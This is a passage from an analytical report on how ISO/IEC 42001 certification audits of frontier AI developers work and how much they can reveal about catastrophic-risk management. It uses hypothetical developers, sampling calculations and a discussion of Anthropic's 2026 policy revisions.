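Control A.3.3, on reporting concerns, may be more useful for catastrophic risk than it looks, because staff are likely to hear about a skipped test or an alarming result long before anyone outside does. Annex B recommends confidential or anonymous reporting, protection from reprisals, qualified people with the power to investigate and resolve concerns, and timely escalation to management. An auditor can check most of this by reading the procedure and asking a few engineers whether they know how to use it. However, the guidance describes an internal channel, so it offers little help if the concern is about senior management.

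This guidance has limited force. Clause 6.1.3 requires the developer to consider Annex B, but the developer doesn't have to document or justify in its Statement of Applicability (SoA) which parts it followed. For example, an auditor could not fail the developer solely because its reporting channel isn't anonymous.

### The argument that certification shows existence but not adequacy

People who treat the certificate as paperwork can make a strong case from these clauses that it is evidence of conformity to the standard but not of adequate risk management. The developer writes its own criteria for acceptable risk and assesses its risks against them. Managers it has designated accept whatever risk remains, and its top management reviews whether the system as a whole is adequate. The auditor checks that each step took place, but no one outside the company has to decide whether its criteria for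 acceptable risk are strict enough.

Dhiman's reading of the standard points to the same gap. Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025) add in *CORTEX* that ISO/IEC 42001 contains no technical classification of AI failures and no way to score how exposed a system is. They were proposing their own scoring method, so they had a reason to stress the problem, but the standard's text supports them. Two AI developers can therefore both record a risk as "medium" and mean different things, whereas organizations in cybersecurity can score risk with shared methods such as CVSS.

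This openness is deliberate. According to its introduction, the standard "avoids specific guidance on management processes" and leaves organizations to combine other frameworks with their own experience. This also fits the ban on performance limits in ISO's common rules. The approach has a practical basis too, since a single limit could hardly suit both a hospital's scheduling tool and a frontier model. AI Standards Hub describes early adopters who consider AI risks more subjective than other kinds and hard to identify because the systems change so quickly. The standard gives them a formal structure for dealing with such risks, which is useful to a company that had none before.

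The argument does overstate how free the developer is. The developer's risk assessment process must be able to produce "valid" results, and it must estimate the "realistic" likelihood of a risk where applicable. The treatment options must be "appropriate", and the people whose work affects AI performance must be competent. The risk criteria must also help distinguish acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. If a developer set its threshold so high that no imaginable model could reach it, an auditor could reasonably object that the criterion doesn't do this.

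A determined auditor could use words like "valid" and "appropriate" to ask who chose the threshold, what evidence they had, and whether they understood the relevant biology. A developer with no answers would have trouble defending its threshold. But if a qualified employee has written a rationale, the auditor would have to show that it is wrong, and these words provide no agreed measure for doing so. A carefully argued threshold that is too lax is therefore much harder to challenge than a careless one.

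### How much ISO/IEC 42006 adds

Supporters of certification can make a better reply by citing ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for certifiers. Some of its clauses, which NABCB reproduces in its checklist, require certifiers to do more than check that documents exist and that people follow them.

The most demanding requirement is Clause 9.1.3, which requires the certified scope to include all significant processes and risks, and the Statement of Applicability to reflect them. The certifier must ensure this, so it can't simply adopt the developer's list. It must judge for itself which risks are significant for a company that trains frontier models. If it does, it should notice when biological misuse is missing.

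Clause 9.2.1.3 also requires the certifier to ensure that the risk assessment and treatment "adequately" reflect the developer's activities. Here "adequately" refers to coverage. A developer that trains models but has assessed only its chatbot would fall short, while one that has assessed all its activities might meet the requirement even if it tolerates a great deal of risk.

Clause 9.2.1.2 sets three objectives for the audit, all of which sound like tests of adequacy. One is to determine whether the AI management system (AIMS) is effective, but ISO/IEC 42001 defines effectiveness as the extent to which an organization does what it planned and gets the results it planned. By this definition, an organization that planned to block only the most extreme requests for help with weapons has an effective system if it blocks them.

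Another objective is to ensure that the client has identified the necessary controls "based on the risk assessment". If the developer's assessment rates theft of its model weights as a severe risk and the SoA has no control against theft, the certifier must object, even if the records are in order. But the check depends on the developer's own assessment, so a developer that rates theft as a minor risk needs few controls against it.

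The remaining audit objective is to determine that the client has achieved its AIMS objectives. This could come very close to a check of adequacy. Suppose a developer's stated objective is that no model it releases gives a novice meaningful help in making a pathogen. To find out whether this is true, the certifier would have to look at the tests and form an opinion on them. But the developer is free to choose an objective that is easier to measure and achieve, such as completing every planned evaluation before launch. The rule may even encourage modest objectives, since a developer with ambitious ones is more likely to fail its audit.

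ISO/IEC 17021-1 has a similar effect. Its audit criteria include the client's own documented processes as well as the published standard, and under ISO/IEC 42006 the second audit stage aims to confirm that the client follows its own policies and procedures. So if a developer writes a strict rule into its management system, an outsider checks whether the developer follows it. This outside check on a company's promises is probably the most valuable thing certification can do for catastrophic risk, but it lasts only as long as the company keeps those promises in the system.

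ISO/IEC 42006 thus moves certification some way from checking that risk processes exist towards checking that they are adequate. A certifier that does its job should notice if the developer has left out a significant risk, lacks a control that its own assessment calls for, or is failing to meet one of its goals. But these clauses don't require the certifier to decide whether the threshold itself is safe, or give it a measure for doing so. That judgement needs a different kind of review, by specialists in the danger concerned.

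### Three invented developers

In a hypothetical example, three developers, A, B and C, have each trained a model of about the same ability and want to be certified. A and B run the same test, in which volunteers with no training in biology attempt a harmless laboratory exercise that stands in for making a pathogen. Volunteers who use only the internet complete 18% of the steps, and those who also use the model complete 30%, a gain of 12 percentage points.

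Under Company A's risk criteria, any gain above 5 points is unacceptable without further safeguards, so the company holds the model back for two months until the safeguards are ready. Company B's threshold is a gain of 40 points. It records the result, a designated manager accepts the remaining risk, and the company releases the model the same week. Both companies have followed their own procedures, and both could be certified.

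An auditor who thinks B's threshold is reckless has a problem. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, every nonconformity must cite a specific requirement and the evidence that the client has failed to meet it. No requirement in ISO/IEC 42001 has a number in it that B has exceeded. The auditor does have a few other routes, depending on what else is in B's files:

- If B's AI policy promises never to release a model that gives novices meaningful help with weapons, the threshold contradicts it. Clause 6.1.2 requires the risk assessment process to be aligned with the policy, so the auditor could write a nonconformity against that clause.
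- If no designated manager accepted the remaining risk, the nonconformity is against Clause 6.1.3.
- If B can't explain how it estimated the likelihood of an attack, the auditor could argue under Clause 6.1.2 that the estimate isn't "realistic".
- If the evidence suggests an immediate and significant risk, ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires the audit team leader to report it to the client and, if possible, to the certifier, which may even end the audit.

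B can avoid the first three by keeping its policy vague and its paperwork complete. The fourth depends on the auditor recognizing the danger and being willing to disrupt a paying client's audit.

A could have the worse audit record. Its procedure requires the test for every update, so if its staff once skipped the test for a minor update, the auditor could write a nonconformity against Clause 8.1. B would have none, because its procedure exempts minor updates. Anyone who compared the two audit reports by counting nonconformities would wrongly prefer B.

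C's impact assessment covers fraud, bias, privacy and misinformation at length, but it doesn't address whether someone could use the model to cause mass casualties. The auditor can cite a requirement for this omission. If C's procedure leaves out foreseeable misuse altogether, the nonconformity is against Clause 6.1.4. If the procedure includes misuse but the team left out this kind when it did the assessment, Clause 8.4 is the better clause to cite, because it requires C to perform the assessment in accordance with Clause 6.1.4. The certifier also has its own duty to make sure that no significant risk is missing.

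C might reply that such misuse wasn't foreseeable. The standard doesn't define "foreseeable", so the auditor needs evidence. If C's terms of use forbid customers to develop weapons, someone at C has foreseen that a customer might try. Other developers' frontier safety frameworks would also be useful evidence, since they publicly identify the same danger.

So C shouldn't be certified until it has dealt with the omission, although an auditor who never thought about weapons could miss it. C may only need to add a line to its assessment stating that it has considered mass-casualty misuse and rates the likelihood as negligible. If C has run no tests, the auditor can ask what makes that estimate realistic. If it has run a weak test and written a plausible explanation, it is in the same position as B. The audit has usefully made C name the danger and record a manager's approval alongside it, but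 it hasn't made C's limit any stricter.

### A certified developer that changed its own limits

Real developers also revise their limits. Anthropic's frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, dates from September 2023. The first version defined levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, it also committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic dropped that pledge in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, about thirteen months after the company announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certification. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over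 a competitor.

The company argues that if one developer stops while its competitors carry on, that developer may lose its influence over the technology without making anyone safer. Version 3.0 begins with recommendations for the whole industry, and an appendix sets out commitments related to competitors. In a personal post defending the change, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. Earlier versions had warned that Anthropic might remove key commitments if other developers weren't following similar ones. The new version also provides for published Risk Reports and external review, so a defender can say that Anthropic gave up a promise it might not have kept in exchange for more disclosure.

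Karnofsky expected some people to be upset that Anthropic was moving away from "hard commitments", and he conceded that it had been easy to get the impression that the policy bound the company. Transformer (February 2026) titled its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*. Critics argue that a promise to stop matters most when competitors are close behind, because a company is then most tempted to continue, so a pledge that lapses in those conditions offers little protection. The earlier warning in the policy weakens the charge that Anthropic broke its word, but it doesn't answer this objection about how much safety remains.

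It is unclear whether any of this concerned the certificate. Anthropic's certification announcement mentions the policy, but that doesn't establish that the policy's thresholds are among the risk criteria of the certified management system, and they may well be outside it. If so, the auditors had no duty to check whether Anthropic kept to them.

If the policy is part of the management system, ISO/IEC 42001 would have governed how Anthropic made the change. Clause 6.3 requires an organization to make changes to that system in a planned way, and the designated managers would have had to approve any new remaining risk. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the company would also have had to tell its certifier without delay about a major change to the system. A well-documented decision to drop the pledge could meet all these requirements.

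If a company removed a pledge to pause, an auditor could try to object under Clause 10.1, which requires an organization to keep improving the suitability, adequacy and effectiveness of its management system. Removing the pledge doesn't look like an improvement in adequacy. But the company could answer that the pledge was no longer suitable because its competitors had made no similar promise. Annex B would support that answer, since its guidance recommends reviewing the AI policy in response to changes that include "business circumstances". Few certifiers seem likely to raise the objection, and those that did would probably not succeed.

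Anthropic also revises its policy more often than certifiers have to audit. It lists versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 between April and May 2026, and the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dates version 3.4 to 8 July. Counting version 3.0, that makes five versions in less than five months, while a certifier has to do a surveillance audit only once a calendar year. Some of the revisions may have been minor, but an auditor checking in July whether Anthropic had followed its policy since the winter would first have to work out which version applied to each decision.

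## Following the audit from stage one to recertification

Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a developer applies for certification, goes through a two-stage audit, waits for a decision, and then has surveillance audits until recertification is due. The timing of these audits and what the auditor asks to see determine which decisions the auditor checks, and against which version of a policy. Certifiers set many of the details themselves, so two developers' audits can differ in ways that neither certificate shows.

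### Before the audit begins

The developer tells the certifier what scope it wants, what sites and processes it has, which work it outsources, and whether a consultant helped build its management system. The certifier asks about consultants to avoid auditing its own advice. Under ISO/IEC 42006, as NABCB reproduces it, a certifier may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk, or carry out their internal audits under another name.

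The certifier must also ask whether the developer considers any information too sensitive for the auditors to see, such as source code, raw data or records of how well its controls work. A frontier developer might want to withhold the results of its biological-weapons tests, since a detailed record of what a model got right could help an attacker. The certifier must then judge whether it can audit the system adequately without that information. If it can't, it must tell the developer that the audit won't take place until they have arranged access. The certificate doesn't have to record any of this, so a reader should ask the developer whether it withheld anything from the auditors.

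For a routine audit, the certifier agrees the dates with the developer, sends it an audit plan, and names the auditors early enough for the developer to object to one of them. During the visit, a guide from the developer normally accompanies each auditor.

### Stage one

Stage one is mostly about design. The auditor reads the documents that ISO/IEC 42001 requires, including the AI policy, the risk assessment and the statement of applicability (SoA), and talks to staff to judge whether the developer is ready for stage two. Under a checklist from Hong Kong's Innovation and Technology Commission, which covers the general standard for certifiers, the auditor also evaluates whether the client is planning and performing internal audits and management reviews. A developer that has only just written its procedures and has never used them should not pass this stage.

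The visit usually lasts two days, according to the certifier LRQA's client note *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Audit process*. LRQA's auditors use some of that time to interview top management and to check that the chosen controls address the risks the company has identified. This is probably the best time for an auditor to notice if the risk assessment leaves out weapons or loss of control, because the auditor is looking at the whole assessment and not yet at individual records.

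The auditor then writes a report, which the certifier must review before starting stage two. The auditor must also tell the developer about any "areas of concern" that could become nonconformities, and the certifier must consider how much time the developer needs to resolve them. *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* (Tamura, 2025), by a manager at Schellman, the certifier that Anthropic, AWS and IBM used, puts the usual gap between the stages at four to twelve weeks and the limit at six months. Schellman's *ISO Certification Services Processes*, which covers four older standards such as ISO/IEC 27001, allows one to nine months.

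Giving a developer time to fix problems is sensible because the aim is a working system, but it affects how much a clean result shows. Gauthier and Leist report that IBM completed the process in under three months with no nonconformities, and credit the company's mature governance. They may be right, but a company could announce the same result after correcting a dozen areas of concern between the two stages, or after paying for a readiness assessment, an optional review that Tamura recommends for finding gaps before the formal audit.

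### Stage two

In stage two, the auditor compares what the developer does with what it has written down. Under ISO/IEC 42006, the auditor evaluates how effectively the developer has implemented its system and confirms that it "adheres to its own policies, objectives and procedures". According to the Hong Kong checklist, the auditor must at least cover conformity with every requirement of the standard, progress against the main objectives, the control of operations, internal audits, management review, and management's responsibility for the company's policies.

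To do this, auditors interview people, watch processes and read a sample of the records. Tamura estimates that this typically takes three to nine days or more. LRQA also tests whether committees, risk assessment processes and complaint handling work as described. It expects the client to show that its assessment of AI risks is "relevant and appropriate" to the operation in scope, and an auditor could use that requirement to ask a frontier developer about weapons.

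The auditors discuss each nonconformity with the developer to make sure that the evidence is accurate, but they may not suggest a cause or remedy. They may also record an "opportunity for improvement", which is a comment on something that already conforms, but they can't use that label for a real nonconformity. Such comments could be useful for catastrophic risk. If an auditor thought Company B's threshold was reckless but had no requirement to cite against it, the auditor could still put the concern in the report, where B's managers would read it.

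At the closing meeting, the team leader presents the conclusions to the developer's managers and agrees with them on a deadline for responding to any nonconformities. The leader must also explain that the evidence came from a sample and is therefore uncertain. If the developer and the auditors still disagree about a finding, the auditors record the disagreement and refer it to the certifier.

### Major and minor nonconformities

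A nonconformity is major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and minor if it does not. An auditor may classify a nonconformity as major if there is significant doubt that the client has effective control of a process. Several minor nonconformities with the same requirement can also amount to a major one, because together they may show that the system is failing.

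A nonconformity's grade determines what the certifier must do before issuing a certificate. For a major nonconformity, it must verify that the developer has corrected the problem and dealt with its cause. If it can't do this within six months of the last day of stage two, it must repeat stage two before recommending certification. For a minor nonconformity, it only has to review and accept the developer's plan for fixing it. It can then issue the certificate and check at the next audit whether the developer carried out the plan.

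The Dutch accreditation body, RvA, objected when a certifier gave a certificate to a company it knew was not meeting every requirement. The case appears in European Accreditation's *Question 35.10 Definition of nonconformity*. The company wanted a quality management certificate but couldn't show that its management review had considered whether its actions on risks were working. The certifier graded this failure as minor because the quality department had evidently been managing the subject. The company added the topic to its review template, promised to use the template the following year, and received its certificate. RvA argued that the 2011 edition of the rules would have required the certifier to call the failure major and verify the correction before issuing the certificate.

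The published reply, from March 2018, defends the certifier's approach. The rules now distinguish two kinds of nonconformity, and a decision can be conditional when the nonconformity is minor. This is practical, since holding up a certificate for months over a missing date on a form would be silly. But RvA was right about the consequence, which is that a developer can hold a new certificate while minor nonconformities are still open. Outsiders won't see them unless the developer shares the audit report. In RvA's example, the open question was whether top management looked at how well the company's risk measures were working, and that question would be serious at a frontier developer.

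Some certifiers appear to ask for more. Schellman's procedure calls for verified corrections, "as necessary", whenever a client has not met a requirement of the standard, and for evidence of correction even for other nonconformities. The procedure doesn't mention ISO/IEC 42001, so someone relying on a Schellman certificate should ask whether it applies to AI audits.

The grade also depends on what the management system is for. The reply to RvA points out that intended results vary from one organization to another, even between companies of similar size in the same business. Suppose a developer releases a model without the required approval. The failure looks major if the system exists to prevent dangerous releases, but an auditor could more easily call it minor if the system's stated purpose is reliable service to customers. LRQA's definition would support a major grade even then, because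 it treats significant doubt about a company's "public commitments" as grounds for a major nonconformity. A published frontier safety framework is arguably such a commitment.

### The certification decision

The auditors recommend certification, but the certifier must give the decision to someone who took no part in the audit. That person can reject the recommendation. Schellman promises clients a decision within four weeks of the end of stage two.

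This separation helps guard against an auditor who has become too friendly with the client or who wants to finish the job. It is less useful against an oversight, because the decision-maker works mainly from the audit report. If the auditors never asked about internal use of unreleased models, the decision-maker is unlikely to discover a problem with it.

### Surveillance and recertification

The first surveillance audit must take place within 12 months of the certification decision. After that, the certifier must do at least one each calendar year, except in a recertification year. The gap between two surveillance audits can therefore be longer than a year, for example from September of one year to December of the next. Certifiers may audit more often, and LRQA says it normally visits every six months.

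Every surveillance audit must cover:

- internal audits and management review
- what the client has done about earlier nonconformities
- how the client handles complaints
- whether the system is achieving the client's objectives and its intended results
- progress on planned improvements
- continuing control of operations
- any changes
- how the client uses certification marks and refers to its certificate

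ISO/IEC 42006 also requires the certifier to review complaints it has received about the client, and to report the current version of the SoA and any significant changes since the last audit.

A surveillance audit need not examine the full system. The certifier has to monitor representative areas and functions regularly, but it can leave out a particular department or control in a given year. Tamura says that surveillance takes about a third as long as the initial audit and often relies on sampling, while the initial audit assesses all the Annex A controls in scope. The list above doesn't name the risk assessment or the impact assessment, but a certifier would struggle to justify ignoring them, because ISO/IEC 42006 requires it to adapt its surveillance to the risks of the client's AI systems. It could still reasonably look at dangerous-capability testing one year and data quality the next.

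Surveillance also involves less independent checking within the certifier. If the team leader reaches a positive conclusion, the certifier may keep the certificate in force without a separate review. If there is a major nonconformity, the leader must report it so that competent people outside the audit team can decide whether the certificate should continue. LRQA normally follows a major nonconformity with a special visit within three months, which it describes as the first phase of its suspension process.

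In the third year, the recertification audit covers the whole system again. The auditors review the earlier surveillance reports and the system's performance over the cycle, and they may repeat stage one if the company or its circumstances have changed significantly. The developer must correct any major nonconformity, and the certifier must verify the correction, before the old certificate expires. Otherwise, the certificate lapses. The certifier can restore it within six months once the remaining work is complete. After six months, the developer has to go through at least another stage two.

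### What can happen between audits

Under Clause 8.5.3 of ISO/IEC 17021-1, the certifier's contract must require the developer to report, without delay, anything that may affect its management system's ability to keep meeting the standard. Examples include changes in ownership, key managers or technical staff, sites, the scope of operations, and major processes. The developer should therefore tell the certifier promptly if the person who approves releases resigns or a reorganization moves safety testing into the product division.

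The examples do not include a new model, so a developer could release its most capable model yet and reasonably conclude that it had nothing to report, as long as it used its existing procedure. The rule also depends on the developer recognizing that a change matters. Once the certifier knows of a change, it must take action "as appropriate", which could mean anything from filing the notice to ordering an audit.

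Certifiers can audit at short notice or without warning to investigate a complaint, respond to a change or follow up a suspension. They must tell clients in advance what conditions would lead to such an audit. Schellman treats these audits as additional to the normal schedule and may also add surveillance because of an incident.

A certifier must suspend a certificate if, for example, the client has persistently or seriously failed to meet the requirements or won't allow audits as often as the rules demand. A client can also ask for a suspension. The certificate is invalid during the suspension, which usually lasts no more than six months. If the client doesn't resolve the problem in the time allowed, the certifier must withdraw the certificate or reduce its scope.

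Reducing a certificate's scope could hide a failure that matters for catastrophic risk. Suppose a developer's certificate covers its API and its research division, and the research division repeatedly ignores the rules on internal use of new models. Under the certification rules, the certifier must remove the research division from the scope, but the API business can stay certified. The new certificate would accurately describe what it covers, but a customer who saw only that certificate would not know that the certifier had removed the research division, or why.

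Outsiders are most likely to notice a suspension or withdrawal in a certifier's online directory, but only if they check at the right time. Schellman's directory shows when a certificate is suspended, according to its *ISO Business Policy*. BSI's *Certification Business Policy* says its directory shows whether a certificate is current, suspended or withdrawn in the last month. BSI also says it suspends clients only in exceptional circumstances, so the lack of a suspension is weak evidence that a client has had no serious problems.

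### How an outsider can complain

Anyone can complain about a certified developer. ISO's *Making a complaint about a claim of certification* directs people to the certifier that issued the certificate. Schellman accepts complaints about its clients through its online *Compliance Inquiry Form*.

A complaint is most likely to succeed if it concerns the management system. The certifier may be unable to judge whether a model is dangerous. It can do more with a complaint that a developer didn't follow its own policy, for example that the policy requires testing before release, but the model came out on 3 March and the developer's report dates the tests to 10 March. The complainant should include the certificate number and explain why the activity seems to be within the certificate's scope. They don't need to know which clause the developer may have broken, although naming one could help.

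The certifier first confirms that the complaint concerns a certification it is responsible for. It then gathers information, considers whether the developer's management system is effective, and refers any valid complaint to the developer. Someone with no previous involvement in the matter must make or approve the decision. Schellman's procedure is to acknowledge a complaint within five business days and give a progress update at least once a month. The certifier may also audit the developer. Bureau Veritas' *Complaints and Appeals* says that the client will be notified of the reasons for such an audit.

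A complainant who is dissatisfied with the certifier's answer can go to the accreditation body, which for Schellman is ANAB. ANAB's *Complaint* form asks people to try the certifier or the certified organization first. ANAB reviews the complaint, investigates if it considers this applicable, and tells the complainant the outcome.

The complainant may learn very little beyond that outcome. The usual confidentiality rules still cover the audit report and the developer's internal documents. The certifier must decide with the developer and the complainant whether to make the complaint and its resolution public. Schellman says it does not publish complaints or findings unless a court requires it.

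An employee who wants to complain should be careful. The certifier has to treat information about the complainant as confidential, and ANAB won't reveal a complainant's identity without permission unless the law requires it. But if only three people knew that the developer had skipped a test, it may be able to guess which of them complained once the certifier passes on the details.

Even if a complaint doesn't trigger a special audit, the certifier must review it at the next surveillance audit. The certifier must also consider complaints from users of certification when it decides on recertification. For a member of the public, a complaint may be the only way to influence what an auditor looks at.

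### One release decision

Suppose another developer, Company D, has a simple release procedure. Before any launch, a team tests the model for dangerous capabilities, and the head of safety reads the results and signs a release form. D has its stage one audit in April. On 12 May, it launches a model that the team has tested, but the head of safety is traveling and never signs the form. Stage two is in June, and the first surveillance audit is a year later.

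| Audit | Records the auditor could ask for | What would conform | Chance of finding the missing signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage one, April | The release procedure, risk criteria and SoA | The procedure names an approver and puts the tests and approval before launch | None, because the launch hasn't happened, though the auditor could notice a loophole in the procedure |
| Stage two, June | Release forms, test reports and launch dates for a sample of models | The head of safety signed before each launch, with the test results available | Good if the sample includes this model, and poor if it doesn't |
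| First surveillance, the following June | A list of launches since the last audit, recent release forms, internal audit reports and management review records | The sampled approvals are in order, and D has corrected the problems it found | Low for a fresh sample, which would probably come from newer models, but better if an internal audit or a complaint has raised the matter |
| Recertification, in the third year | Earlier audit reports and a sample from the whole system | The system has worked over the full cycle | Low unless an earlier report mentions it |

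If the auditor picks this model in June, the blank form is easy to spot. D has broken its own procedure, and one missing signature among several complete forms would probably count as a minor nonconformity. D could propose changing its launch software to block any release until the head of safety has signed. The certifier could accept this plan and issue the certificate in July, before D has made the change. By then customers would have been using the model for about two months, and the certification rules would not automatically require D to withdraw it. If two other forms were also blank, the auditor could reasonably call the failure major, and D would have to show that it had fixed the problem before it got a certificate.

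Now suppose the head of safety signs the form on 15 May, three days after the launch. The form looks complete, so the auditor has to compare its date with the launch date to spot the late signature. If the head of safety backdates the form to 11 May, the auditor would need an email, a system log or an honest answer from a member of staff to find out. An interview might work better than more paperwork. The auditor could ask the engineer who launched the model how they knew they had permission.

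D's staff could also hide the launch from the auditor without falsifying anything. If they class the model as a minor update, the procedure may not require a signature, in which case no form will exist. If they release it only to their own colleagues, it may fall outside the certified scope. An auditor who starts with the release forms will miss both cases, but has a much better chance of finding them by starting with a list of every model that anyone at D has used and asking for the form for each.

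D's own internal auditor could also notice the blank form in August, report it to top management, and get the launch software changed. The surveillance auditor would then see a failure, a correction and evidence that the correction works, which should count in D's favor. Internal checks like this can do more than an outside audit because D's internal auditor is there all year.

### Yearly audits and frequent releases

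The Company D example follows one launch, but a real developer may have many more between audits. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 on 30 June 2026 and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July. By 2 October, Anthropic (2026) had added Claude Sonnet 5.5 to its Transparency Hub, where it also mentioned Claude Opus 5.5. At that pace of four models in about three months, auditors would have a dozen or more release decisions to choose from at each annual audit.

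A certifier could fairly answer that it doesn't need to examine every launch. If the same people follow the same procedure each time, a few well-chosen examples can show much about the rest. Anthropic also seems to have a routine, since both cards report evaluations under its Responsible Scaling Policy before deployment. But a sample is less informative when the procedure keeps changing, as Anthropic's policy did in 2026, so an auditor would ideally examine a launch under each version.

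Launches also differ in how much is at stake. Anthropic judged that Sonnet 5 did not advance its capability frontier and that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than a model already on general release. If a developer's procedure requires fewer tests for such models, an auditor should check who makes that judgement, when, and on what evidence. The auditor should also include any model that did advance the frontier, because a random selection could easily contain only routine upgrades.

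The main difficulty is that if someone skips an approval just after a surveillance audit, the auditor may not find out for a year, and by then the developer may have replaced the model. The auditor can get the procedure corrected for the next launch but can't undo the earlier one. Visits every six months, which LRQA normally makes, would shorten the delay. A short-notice audit before an especially risky launch would be better still, but the certifier would need to know about the launch in advance, and the reporting rules don't clearly require the developer to tell it.

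## Estimating what the audit could have found

An audit's power is the chance that it would detect a particular failure if the failure existed. If a powerful audit finds nothing, the failure probably isn't there. An audit with little power would probably have found nothing whether or not the failure existed. Certificates don't state the audit's power, so a reader has to estimate it from the auditors' time, the records they choose to examine, their knowledge, their access to information, and their freedom to report bad news.

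An audit's chance of detecting a failure can range from high to almost zero, depending on the failure. An auditor who reads a release procedure is very likely to notice if it names no approver, but could easily miss a single launch that didn't follow the procedure.

### Audit time

Certifiers must use Annex A of ISO/IEC 42006 to calculate how long an audit takes. The calculation starts from the number of people in scope who work on AI and the client's role as a producer, provider or user of AI systems. The audit firm Sensiba gives these figures for an initial audit, in auditor days:

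| People in scope | Producer | Developer, provider or user | Several roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| 26–45 | 8.5 | 6 | 11.5 |
| 66–85 | 11 | 7.5 | 15 |
| 126–175 | 13 | 9 | 17.5 |

An auditor day is one auditor working for one day, so a team of four could complete 17.5 auditor days in a working week. Tamura estimates that a surveillance audit takes about a third as long, which would be about six auditor days.

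The figures look plausible compared with what certifiers tell their clients. Tamura's 3 to 9 days for stage two and the 2-day visit in LRQA's *ISO 42001 Client Information Note* add up to 5 to 11 days. Sensiba's table gives about the same range for organizations with up to 45 people in several roles.

Sensiba's table stops at 175 people, and a frontier developer may have many more in scope. Its figures might continue like those in a similar table from the certifier Intertek, which covers audits of IT service management. Up to 175 people, Intertek's figures are within a day of Sensiba's column for providers. They then rise from 9 days at 126–175 people to 12 days at 426–625 and 15 days at 876–1,175. If Annex A rises at the same rate, an audit of a developer with 1,000 people in several roles would take about 29 auditor days. This is only a guess based on a different standard, and the developer's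 certifier would have the real figure.

The table is also only a starting point. The contents list in a late draft from ISO (2025) shows that Annex A has sections on adjusting the audit time and deviating from the baseline. The certifier must record and justify the duration, so a developer that wants to be open could ask for the calculation and share it.

Seventeen and a half days is about 140 working hours. The auditors have to cover seven clauses and up to 38 controls in that time, an average of about three hours each, including report writing and team discussions. They can spend longer on what matters most, but an even split would leave only those three hours for the control on testing, which might have to cover every dangerous-capability test the developer ran. The certifier must add time if it needs to evaluate corrective actions.

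A narrow scope shortens the audit because it reduces the headcount. Suppose 150 of a developer's 1,000 employees work on the certified API business, and the developer describes itself as having several roles. The table then gives 17.5 days. If the developer defines the business more tightly and counts only 40 employees, the table gives 11.5 days, or 6 if the developer also describes itself only as a provider. A shorter audit can still be thorough, since 11.5 days for 40 people is more time per person than 17.5 days for 150. But the audit doesn't cover the people left out, who may include those training the next model.

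The count involves some judgement. Sensiba advises clients to include contractors and supporting teams such as IT and cybersecurity, and to convert part-time AI work into full-time equivalents. Ten biologists who each spend a tenth of their time testing models would therefore count as one person, although their work might be the most important in the company for catastrophic risk.

A certifier may also combine the audit with one for another standard, such as ISO/IEC 27001. This saves the developer from answering the same question twice, and the rules require that combining audits not make them worse. If auditors spent three weeks at a developer, some of those days may have gone to the other standard rather than to the AI management system.

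### Sampling release decisions

Auditors gather evidence by sampling, so they can miss a failure that the records clearly show. Suppose a developer made 60 release decisions in a year, including updates and internal releases, and 3 of them bypassed the required safety review. An auditor picks 10 of the 60 at random and checks each one properly.

The simplest approach is to calculate the chance of missing all three. The auditor leaves 50 of the 60 decisions unexamined, so the chance that the first bypass is among them is 50 in 60. If it is, 49 of the other 59 decisions are also unexamined, and then 48 of the remaining 58:

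50/60 × 49/59 × 48/58 = 0.57

The auditor therefore misses all three bypasses 57% of the time and finds at least one 43% of the time. The same method gives the other figures in this table:

| Bypasses among 60 decisions | Chance of finding at least one, 10 sampled | Chance of finding at least one, 20 sampled | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 43% | 71% | 38 |
| 1 | 17% | 33% | 57 |

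Doubling the sample helps a good deal, but the auditor would have to check almost every decision to be nearly sure of finding a single bypass. Repeating the audit each year helps less than one might hope. If the developer bypassed one review a year for three years, and the auditor sampled 10 of 60 decisions each year, the chance of catching at least one bypass would be only 42%.

A customer can also use these numbers to work out how reassuring a clean result should be. Suppose the customer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the developer had three bypasses and a 50% chance that it had none. After a clean sample of 10, the chance of three bypasses falls to 36%, and after a clean sample of 20 it falls to 22%. A clean sample is therefore some evidence that there were no bypasses, but it doesn't settle the question.

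The calculation gives a high estimate of the auditor's chance of finding a bypass because it assumes that the auditor would recognize any bypass in the sample. If an auditor recognized only half of them, perhaps because the forms had been filled in afterwards, the chance of finding at least one of the three with a sample of 10 would fall from 43% to 23%. Sampling could not find a bypass that left no entry on the auditor's list.

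Auditors can choose their sample by risk instead of at random. Under the ISO/IEC 42006 clauses that NABCB reproduces, the stage one review should support a "risk-based selection of audit evidence" for stage two. An auditor could ask which releases happened under unusual pressure, for example because a competitor had just launched a model, testing finished late, the usual approver was away, or the model was the developer's most capable so far. Suppose 12 of the 60 decisions fit this description, and the auditor draws all 10 sampled decisions from those 12. If all three bypasses are in this group, the auditor must find at least one, because only two of the 12 are left unexamined. If there is a single bypass and it is in the group, the chance of finding it is 83%, compared with 17% for a random sample of all 60.

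Targeted sampling works better because people usually skip a review for a reason, and the reason often leaves traces. However, the auditor has to guess the reason correctly. If the bypass was a routine update that nobody thought worth reviewing, an auditor who looks only at the 12 decisions made under pressure will miss it. A sensible compromise is to take most of the sample from the risky group and a few decisions at random from the rest. The random picks also make it harder for the developer to predict which records the auditor will check.

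If a developer releases only a dozen important models a year, an auditor could check the approval for each one instead of sampling, and then sample the updates and internal releases. A customer could reasonably ask whether the auditors did this.

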